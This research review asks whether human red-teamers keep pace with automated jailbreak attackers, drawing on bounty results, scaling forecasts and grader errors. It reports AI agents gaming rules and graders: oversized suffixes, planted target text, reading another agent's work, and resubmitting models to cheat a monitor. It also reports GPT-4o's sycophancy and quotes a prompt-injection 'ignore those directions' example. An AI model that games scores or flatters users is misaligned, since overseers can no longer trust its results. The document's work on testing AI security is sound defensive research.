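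With the full library, the agents made most of their progress by combining parts of published methods and tuning the result. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get a search unstuck, such as changing some tokens at random after a long period without improvement. *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new kind of algorithm. Its researchers suspect this is partly due to their set-up, because an agent had to run a complete attack to learn anything, whereas a person can test part of an idea and look at what went wrong.

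The agents were more inventive at getting around the rules. After about 95 attempts in one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began making the suffix longer than allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. This lowered the loss on the practice task but did not help on new requests. GPT-5.5 noticed within eight attempts that it could put the target text into the starting suffix, which solved the practice task without improving the search. In another run, it found that a Claude agent was using the same processors, read that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

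## Whether people can still attack systems more capable than they are

OpenAI built GPT-Red on GPT-5.5 and can build the next version on a more capable model. Human testers don't improve as quickly. If attackers have to be about as capable as their targets, people will eventually fall too far behind to test the strongest models.

### The capability gap

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tried to quantify this argument. They used language models as stand-ins for human attackers so that they could score attacker and target on the same test, MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on subjects from law and psychology to engineering. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that none would refuse to attack, and tested more than 600 pairings of attackers with 29 target models.

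The attackers used PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a fourth method based on persuasion techniques, all of which produce readable messages like those a person would write. They had up to about 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. For each pair of attacker and target, Panfilov and colleagues kept the best method's result.

More capable attackers did better, and success dropped quickly once the target outscored the attacker. To describe the pattern, the researchers converted every percentage with the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). This stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The fitted relation is

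logit(ASR) = k × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] + b

where the ASR is the share of requests that the attacker got answered within its attempts, and the part in square brackets is the capability gap. The median line across targets has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

For the forecast, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. Suppose a future model scores 95%. The logits of the two scores are 2.18 and 2.94, a gap of about −0.77. The right-hand side is then 1.73 × (−0.77) − 0.79 = −2.12, which converts back to an ASR of 11%. The table gives the same calculation for other targets, and for a person who would score only 60%.

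| Target's score | Predicted ASR, person at 89.8% | Predicted ASR, person at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82% | 17% |
| 80% | 64% | 8% |
| 90% | 30% | 2% |
| 95% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 0.03% |

The forecast depends heavily on where people are placed on the scale, and no human jailbreakers took the exam. The 89.8% figure matches a common estimate of expert accuracy on MMLU, the easier test that MMLU-Pro was based on. That estimate pools specialists from many fields, and one person would probably score far lower. MMLU-Pro may also be the wrong exam, because the attackers' success followed their scores in social sciences more closely than those in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuasion matters, and a model that surpasses people in physics may not surpass them in persuasion.

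The formula also seems to underestimate people. Scale AI's six testers got GPT-4o to answer 98% of harmful requests. Even with a person's score set at 89.8%, the formula predicts that rate only for a target scoring about 37%, roughly the level of a Qwen model with three billion parameters, and GPT-4o is far more capable. The testers had more time and could spread an attack over a long conversation, so the formula may describe 25 attempts by these four programs well but be a poor guide to what a determined person can do. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people can use what they discover on one request in the next, which their attackers could not do.

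A less obvious weakness is how Panfilov and colleagues fitted the line. For each target, they compared attackers of different ability, so k measures how much an attacker gains by being more capable. The forecast then keeps the attacker fixed and makes the target more capable, which assumes that capability protects a target as much as it helps an attacker. This assumption has some support, because a curve fitted to Qwen targets also predicted the results for newer Google and OpenAI models, all more capable than any of the attackers. But newer models have usually had more safety work too. Four early Llama models had low capability scores and were still much harder to break than the trend implied, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training.

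### One weak spot

The case against the forecast is that an attacker doesn't need to be better than the system overall. The Go adversary loses to amateurs but could beat KataGo because it only had to be better in one kind of position.

That adversary had advantages that few attackers of a deployed model share. It trained against fixed copies of KataGo, each game ended in a clear win or loss, and nobody was trying to stop it. A company can investigate an account that repeatedly triggers its filters and fix a weakness soon after learning of it, so attackers are in much the same position as the poker professionals who faced Libratus.

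Jailbreakers may also need to find more than one weak spot. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses on people with no scientific training who want a model's help to make a weapon. Such a person would need detailed, correct answers to many different questions, so a defence can fail on several of them and still stop the project. The paper therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a field.

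A successful jailbreak can make the model worse at the task the attacker wants help with. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered hard science questions. One lowered its accuracy from 74% to 32%, and the other lowered it to 49%. Attackers using these jailbreaks would have got the help of a much weaker model, whereas KataGo's opponent got a full win.

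People attacking a model with downloadable weights work under the same conditions as the Go researchers: a copy that never changes, unlimited attempts and no monitoring. The developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. The argument from Go therefore applies almost completely, although attackers hardly need to search for weaknesses, since they can remove the safety training directly.

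### Two challenges from Anthropic

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has run the largest tests of how much human effort a universal jailbreak takes. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen users' messages and Claude's answers. They learn from examples that another model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

In the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that 183 people took part over two months and estimates their total effort at about 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. The best attempt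 got six answers with detail similar to an unguarded model's.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic put a newer version online for a week and invited people to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on this and held more than 300,000 chats. The system resisted their attempts for five days, and then four participants got it to answer all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another had a borderline one.

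Chance could explain the difference between the two results. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, 4,720 hours of work would produce none about 28% of the time.

Conditions in the public challenge were unusually close to those in Go. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, and participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out by following the model's instructions. Even with this help, hundreds of people produced only one or two universal jailbreaks.

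Cunningham and colleagues later ran bounties on four versions of the safeguards, again with eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and as universal if it got all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
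| Prompts and answers screened separately | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Answers screened together with their prompts | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first screen, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version for general use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

People spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and its one vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues call these the strongest results of the four versions, but one vulnerability is too few to rank the final version with confidence. If it had been as weak as the oldest version, 198,000 independent attempts would still have found at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time. The combined results for the three newer versions are better evidence of progress, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest version's rate.

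The bounties didn't attract every capable attacker, either. Experts working outside them found universal jailbreaks for the third version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### Expert hours per universal jailbreak

Totals like 3,700 hours are mostly time spent by people who found nothing. The people who found the four universal jailbreaks for the oldest version in the table reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, also reports how long its own staff took to find the jailbreaks they found.

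The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the older one to answer a range of requests about biological misuse, using an attack that was already public. The newer one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

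That record is the best evidence that people can still attack systems more capable than they are. According to the same report, leading models now beat PhD-level experts by up to 60% on open-ended biology questions, so people have kept breaking models that outscore specialists in one of the subjects the safeguards cover. But the fortyfold rise comes from comparing just two models, which is a very small sample, and the institute's Xander Davies calls time a rough measure. Davies (2025) explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team also develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improve, so seven hours of its work in 2025 may represent more than seven hours would have a year earlier.

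Figures for 2026 don't clearly continue the rise. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack help in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release. Some took only hours to find. OpenAI fixed the ones reported to it, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did better in a bounty before its June 2026 release. According to HEAL Security, Anthropic said more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak.

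FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the cost in dollars instead. It built a program that combines known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding one cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The program found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

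The institute's experts had broken GPT-5.6 within hours, so they may have succeeded where the program failed. But they attacked pre-release versions, and OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses they reported. FAR.AI also says that for some models, an experienced jailbreaker who learned from early successes could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

### Why attacks take longer

Attacks may be taking longer because models are more capable, because companies add separate safeguards such as classifiers, or because they train models on earlier attacks. The fortyfold rise is not enough to separate these causes, since the newer model could differ from the older one in all three respects. Part of the rise also comes from the older model being vulnerable to a publicly available attack.

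Other comparisons hold capability constant. Davies mentions a model that his team took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harms. The model was equally capable in both cases, so nearly all of that thirtyfold difference must come from the extra work its developer had put into biology. FAR.AI's four models were all leading models of mid-2026, yet the costs of breaking them differed by a factor of more than 240. The institute also attributes differences in robustness to developers' investment for this reason, and it found almost no relation between capability and robustness in the 2025 agent contest.

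Panfilov and colleagues did find a strong relation between a target's capability and its resistance to attack, after leaving out the early Llama models. Their targets ranged from a Llama model with one billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, a much wider range than in the contest. Capability may well protect a model when the difference in capability is that large, but hardly matter between two leading models.

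The effect of added safeguards is the easiest to isolate. Anthropic sent 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts to the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without classifiers. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4%. The test doesn't measure how many hours of human effort the classifiers add to a jailbreak, because nobody ran the bounty on an unguarded model for comparison.

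The effect of training on earlier attacks is harder to separate from the effect of greater capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the company's newest model without its usual filters, so any improvement must come from the model itself. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests for cyberattack help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits the improvement to new training methods. Some of OpenAI's fixed test prompts came from attackers that had practised on its older models, which makes those models look worse. Astra also did better against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training and that could adapt over several messages, so it had learned more than a list of known attacks.

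But Astra is more capable than Sol as well as better trained. The early Llama models suggest that training can make even a weak model hard to break, at least for automated attackers. A developer could measure how training affects the effort humans need to break a model by giving testers two copies of it, only one of which had trained on earlier attacks, but none of these studies did that.

### People who attack with AI

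The forecast for human attackers holds their ability constant at 89.8%, although people can use AI to help them attack. If a person's AI helper is always as capable as the target, the gap in the formula is zero, and the predicted attack success rate stays at 31% however capable both models become.

An attacker's helper model will usually be somewhat weaker than the target. The strongest models often refuse to write attacks, and the UK institute puts open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the helper scored 85% and the target 90%, the formula would predict an ASR of 17%. That is low, but it comes from only about 25 attempts per request. Attackers whose helpers stay a few months behind would need more attempts, but unlike a person with a fixed score, they wouldn't be shut out.

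Such attacks are already happening, though their results are sometimes disputed. Within days of Claude Fable 5's release, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator said he had bypassed its safeguards with a coordinated group of AI agents. According to the SecurityWeek journalist Kovacs, Anthropic examined Pliny's examples and concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public.

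AI help also makes the record of human hours harder to interpret. Anthropic let participants in its first bounty use any technique, and Sharma and colleagues' definition of a universal jailbreak includes automated jailbreaks. An hour in these figures could have been spent typing prompts by hand or supervising a program that sent thousands.

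## What human testers add, and how to measure it

Automated attackers are least likely to find failures that nobody set them up to look for. A well-documented example comes from ordinary, non-adversarial product testing at OpenAI in spring 2025.

### Failures nobody was testing for

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

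Before the launch, OpenAI had run automated tests of the model's skills and personality, as well as safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users. It had also given the new version to a small number of users and tracked their ratings and habits. Experienced staff had talked to the model too, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". The automated tests generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model, but some of the staff said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' response. Three days after the rollout was complete, it began restoring the old version.

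The user trial was a poor test for sycophancy. The update had begun rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The trial also judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to please raters was bound to do well.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials override the vibe checks. OpenAI also concluded that it had decided wrongly, and promised to block future launches on the basis of such impressions, even when the test and trial results look good.

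The staff helped, but only to a limited extent. None of the hands-on testers reported sycophancy as such, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Others at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the launch tests measured it. The company doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. Suppose 5 updates in 100 have a serious hidden fault, and testers feel uneasy about 4 of those and 19 of the 95 good ones. Then only about one warning in six would be right. A warning would be a good reason to test for another week, but it wouldn't be strong enough evidence to cancel an update.

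People also discovered prompt injection by trying things out. Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples of it. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a text from English to French. The text contained an instruction to ignore those directions and write "Haha pwned!!" instead, and the model followed it. A search program could probably have found a working phrase within minutes, but someone first had to realize that the text being translated could carry an attack. OpenAI's GPT-Red now trains mostly on attacks of this kind.

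Expert knowledge can also reveal a danger that others would miss. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked a varied group of outsiders to test it. Murgia (2023) reported in the Financial Times that one tester expected the model to help everyone do chemistry faster and more accurately, but also saw a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry". OpenAI used the findings to keep such results out of the public version. It takes a chemist to tell whether the model's answers would work in a laboratory, even though anybody could have typed in the same questions.

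Outside experts can change what OpenAI tests for. According to the company's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), its staff choose the first priorities, and the experts then refine or expand them. Afterwards, OpenAI decides whether its existing policies cover what the experts found or it needs new ones.

### Attackers that please the grader

Even when the goal is clear, an attacker trained on a grader's verdicts also learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they attacked StruQ, a defence that trains a model to treat instructions and data differently. They scored their attacker on how likely the model was to print a certain phrase. In one version, the attacker could choose the phrase as well as the text around it. It soon learned to get a high score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing about the defence because language models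 tend to continue repeated patterns.

GPT-Red's predecessors exploited badly written rules. For example, a request for a reply in Chinese counted as breaking a ban on pictograms. In another example from Wallace and colleagues, the system instructions required valid JSON, a data format that needs matching brackets. The attacker asked for an object nested at least 50 levels deep, because models often lose count of the brackets. A model that makes this mistake breaks its instructions without having been persuaded to ignore them.

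OpenAI built one of its GPT-5.6 benchmarks from a collection of attacks that exploit ambiguous rules or graders. A model could improve its score partly by learning how the grader interprets unclear rules.

Grading errors matter more as targets become harder to break. Suppose a grader recognises 80% of real successes and wrongly accepts 2% of failures. The table shows what it would report for 1,000 attempts on a weak model and on a strong one.

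| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 100 | 10 |
| Real successes the grader accepts | 80 | 8 |
| Failures the grader accepts | 18 | 20 |
| False share of reported successes | 18% | 71% |

Training an attacker on these verdicts will make the problem worse, because false successes earn the same reward as real ones and may be easier to repeat.

A person can correct much of this with little effort. For the strong model, the grader reports 28 successes, 20 of them false, and a person who reads all 28 can throw out the false ones. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand for this reason. When OpenAI replayed old human attacks on GPT-5.6, only one success was reported, and a person who inspected it found that it was a grading error.

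Finding the real successes that the grader missed takes far more work. In the example, only two of the 972 rejected attempts are real successes, so a person who read 100 at random would probably find neither. Nasr and colleagues' contest had a better method. Contestants who thought the automatic grader had made a mistake could appeal to a human judge, so the judges only had to review attempts that contestants disputed.

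People make grading errors too. In the sycophancy episode, the errors came from users who pressed thumbs-up. In the 2024 study of professional testers, a GPT-4o filter sometimes overruled the human reviewers, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which side was right. Some disputes have no right answer until somebody rewrites the rule. For example, two careful people could disagree about whether a Chinese character is a pictogram. OpenAI warned in 2024 that as models become more capable, people will need more knowledge to judge the risks of the models' answers.

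### How instructions shape what testers find

Even when a program does all the attacking and grading, a person usually writes its instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 manual red-teaming exercises and 190 automated methods to see how much their instructions vary. Some testers were told little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others received a detailed list of harms with definitions. Instructions for people often include rules about what not to do. Instructions for AI agents more often assign a role, such as expert red-teamer, and many tell the agent that no ethical limits apply.

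The researchers then measured the effect of these differences. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the category, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest added step-by-step instructions for making a particular poison. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version, refined them with PAIR and sent them to five models. Of the 22,500 attacks, about 20,800 gave usable results.

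| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| Examples: included / left out | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Definition of the harm: included / left out | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Target: broad / narrower / one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The effect of naming a specific harm depended on the harm. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best, with 22.7% of attacks succeeding compared with 20.7% for the broadest. For physical harm, they worked worst. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, physical harm attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions but only 5.3% with instructions that named a specific harm. Feffer and colleagues think naming the harm triggered the model's refusals. If testers had used only the specific instructions, the model would have looked much safer.

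The results for examples and definitions are less secure than those for level of detail. The researchers varied the level of detail within every text, but they did not add or remove examples or definitions. Each of the five original texts either had these features or didn't, so however many attacks the researchers ran, they were comparing only five texts, which also differed in other ways.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the range of risks an exercise covers is largely a design decision. As evidence, they report that changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a typical factor of 1.24, and changing the target model by 1.31. Part of the effect of harm type must come from the models, since some harms are easier to elicit than others. But the researchers' practical advice still holds. If an exercise finds few failures of some kind, readers need to see the testers' instructions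 to tell whether the model is robust or the testers were looking elsewhere.

All the attackers in this experiment were AI agents. People might follow the same instructions less closely, or get bored and try something else. That could make them less sensitive to a narrow brief, but nobody tested it here.

### Estimating what both sides missed

Suppose an organisation has people and a search program test the same system separately, and then sorts the results into distinct flaws. People found 40 flaws, the program found 100, and 20 are on both lists. People therefore added 20 flaws to the program's 100, for a total of 120 known flaws.

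The overlap also gives an estimate of how many flaws remain. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. Here the program has "marked" 100 flaws, and half of the 40 that people caught have marks. If those 40 are a fair sample of all the flaws, the program has found half of everything, so there are 200 in total:

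estimated total = found by people × found by the program / found by both = 40 × 100 / 20 = 200

With 120 flaws known, about 80 remain. By this estimate, the program found 50% of the flaws, people found 20%, and together they found 60%. The overlap is small, so chance affects it a lot. A standard margin of error puts the total between roughly 145 and 250, so 25 to 130 flaws could still be unseen.

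The method assumes that one side finding a flaw makes the other side no more or less likely to find it. The table shows what happens when that assumption fails.

| Situation | People | Program | Both | Estimated total | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two searches are independent | 40 | 100 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Another 200 flaws need an idea that neither side has | 40 | 100 | 20 | 200 | 400 |
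| Both sides mostly find the same easy flaws | 40 | 100 | 25 | 160 | 300 |
| People read the program's report and avoid repeats | 40 | 100 | 5 | 800 | 200 |

In the second row, the extra flaws leave all three counts unchanged, so the estimate can't reflect them. The third row assumes 100 easy flaws and 200 hard ones. The program finds 80% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones, while people find 30% and 5%. Because both find easy flaws more often, their findings overlap more than those of independent searches would, and the estimate is about half the real total.

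Shared habits like these are likely in practice, because AI attackers start from models trained on what people write about jailbreaks, and people copy attacks from each other and sometimes from chatbots. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum, as long as neither side saw the other's results. If people deliberately avoid what the program has found, as in the last row, the estimate becomes far too high, though this may still be the most useful way to employ them.

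Suppose a second run of the program costs as much as the human testing did and also finds 100 flaws, 85 of which the first run had already found. It has added 15 flaws where people added 20 for the same money, so the human testing was slightly better value. The overlap between the two runs also gives an estimate of the total number of flaws, 100 × 100 / 85, or about 118. This must be too low, because people and the first run had already found 120 between them. Two runs of the same program search in such similar ways that their overlap makes the system look almost fully explored.

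### When two attacks count as one flaw

All of these numbers depend on how the testers sort attacks into flaws. If they sort by general technique, the program might have used ten techniques and people eight of the same ten. The formula then gives 8 × 10 / 8 = 10, which suggests that nothing is left to find. If they treat every different wording as a separate flaw, the two lists will probably share no flaws, and the formula would divide by zero.

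A more practical rule is to count two attacks as one flaw if a single fix stops both. A developer can test this by fixing the model against one attack and then trying the other. But the count depends on the fix, since a filter that blocks one phrase will leave most variants working, while training on many variants might stop them all. By this rule, the ring in Go counts as several flaws, because retraining KataGo against the original attack didn't stop the later versions.

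Counting flaws also gives a harmless formatting error the same weight as a flaw that leads to the theft of a user's password. Twenty extra flaws found by people could matter more or less than the hundred found by the program.

The best-known comparisons of people and programs count successful attacks or broken scenarios, not how many distinct flaws both sides found. Nasr and colleagues come closest. In their comparison, people broke all 29 scenarios and the search program broke 20 of them. The formula then gives 29 × 20 / 20 = 29, which is just the number of scenarios in the comparison. The two sides may also have broken the same scenario in completely different ways.

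Researchers may already have the data for a proper count of what human and automated testers each find. GPT-Red attacked a copy of the 2025 prompt-injection arena, so human and automated attacks exist for the same kinds of scenario, and Dziemian and colleagues have already sorted the human ones into 27 strategies. Researchers could sort GPT-Red's attacks in the same way and compare the lists for each scenario, ideally without knowing whether a human or GPT-Red wrote each attack. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute used both manual red-teaming and automated techniques to find universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitoring systems. The institute could use its records to count how many jailbreaks each method found and how many both found.

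### How developers divide the work

In 2024, OpenAI described people as good at finding a variety of problems and automated methods as good at producing many attacks. The automated attackers of the time often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work. By 2026 OpenAI had GPT-Red, and its announcement of the system puts more emphasis on the limits of human testing. The company writes that exercises with people take a long time to design and run, and can't produce attacks in the volume and variety that training requires. It still plans to use human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red.

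Developers can combine human and automated red-teaming by starting the program from a person's idea. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI gives GPT-Red an attack that people came up with and asks it to find all the variations. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red responds well to example attacks and to general advice about strategy. A person may need only one success to show that a type of attack exists, and the program can then produce the hundreds of versions the developer needs to train against. Combining them this way also makes credit harder to assign. If GPT-Red produces 500 variations of one person's idea, its success rate goes up even though the person came up with the new type of attack. To measure what people add, OpenAI would have to run GPT-Red without the human attack first.

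In the same article, Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, said it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed. Developers have little data for deciding this, and they continue to pay for human attacks. On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its public contest platform with a prompt-injection challenge offering $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the total for the 2025 arena. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes. New scenarios were to appear each week until 2 November.

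The prize money suggests that these companies expect people to find something their own programs don't. But it is weak evidence that people find new types of flaw, because a developer might also offer prizes to get fresh attacks for training or an independent test to cite.

Good human attackers may also be scarce. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the number of people able and willing to attack leading models has shrunk. When the company started its contests in September 2024, the targets were chatbots. Contestants broke some open models within minutes, and clever contestants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. The top contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking models. Attackers now need more technical skill, since breaking an agent may require planting text on a web page or instructions in an image.

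Gray Swan's online community has stayed at about 15,000 people, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked hard to keep it going. The new platform includes beginners' challenges and training certificates, and the best performers can move on to paid testing. He thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could still become fairly competent without years of experience. A steady supply of newcomers improves coverage because a small group of regulars tends to share the same tricks.

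### Human ideas for fixing failures

An experiment on repairing models suggests that human ideas may not always help a program. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would rid small models of ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and weakness to jailbreaks. Each agent proposed a method, ran it for about half an hour on one graphics processor, received a score on several benchmarks and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

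For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and each agent team's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues make both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

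Their other test is more relevant to using human attacks as starting points. They started 30 new runs, each from one of the human proposals, and compared them with 30 runs where the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. The agents had to try the human idea first but could drop it if something else worked better. Agents in both groups began by reading a survey of published research, so even the unguided runs drew on a great deal of human work. The result shows only that one more idea from an experienced researcher added little to what the agents could already read.

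Human ideas are more valuable for finding failures than for fixing them. One good method is enough to fix a fault, so it does little harm if the agents all settle on the same approach. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and that the variety of methods had no clear relation to the score. A red team that used the same approach 98% of the time could miss most of a system's weaknesses.

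The agents also had reliable goals, because people had chosen the ten faults and the benchmarks that measured them, and the agents could not see the test questions. Even so, a monitor caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure, and that this leaves the agents without a score to improve.

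This experiment had several benchmarks for sycophancy, whereas OpenAI's launch tests in April 2025 had none. Guided by the benchmark scores, the agents closed 26% of the gap between the original model and a perfect result, the smallest improvement on any of the ten faults.
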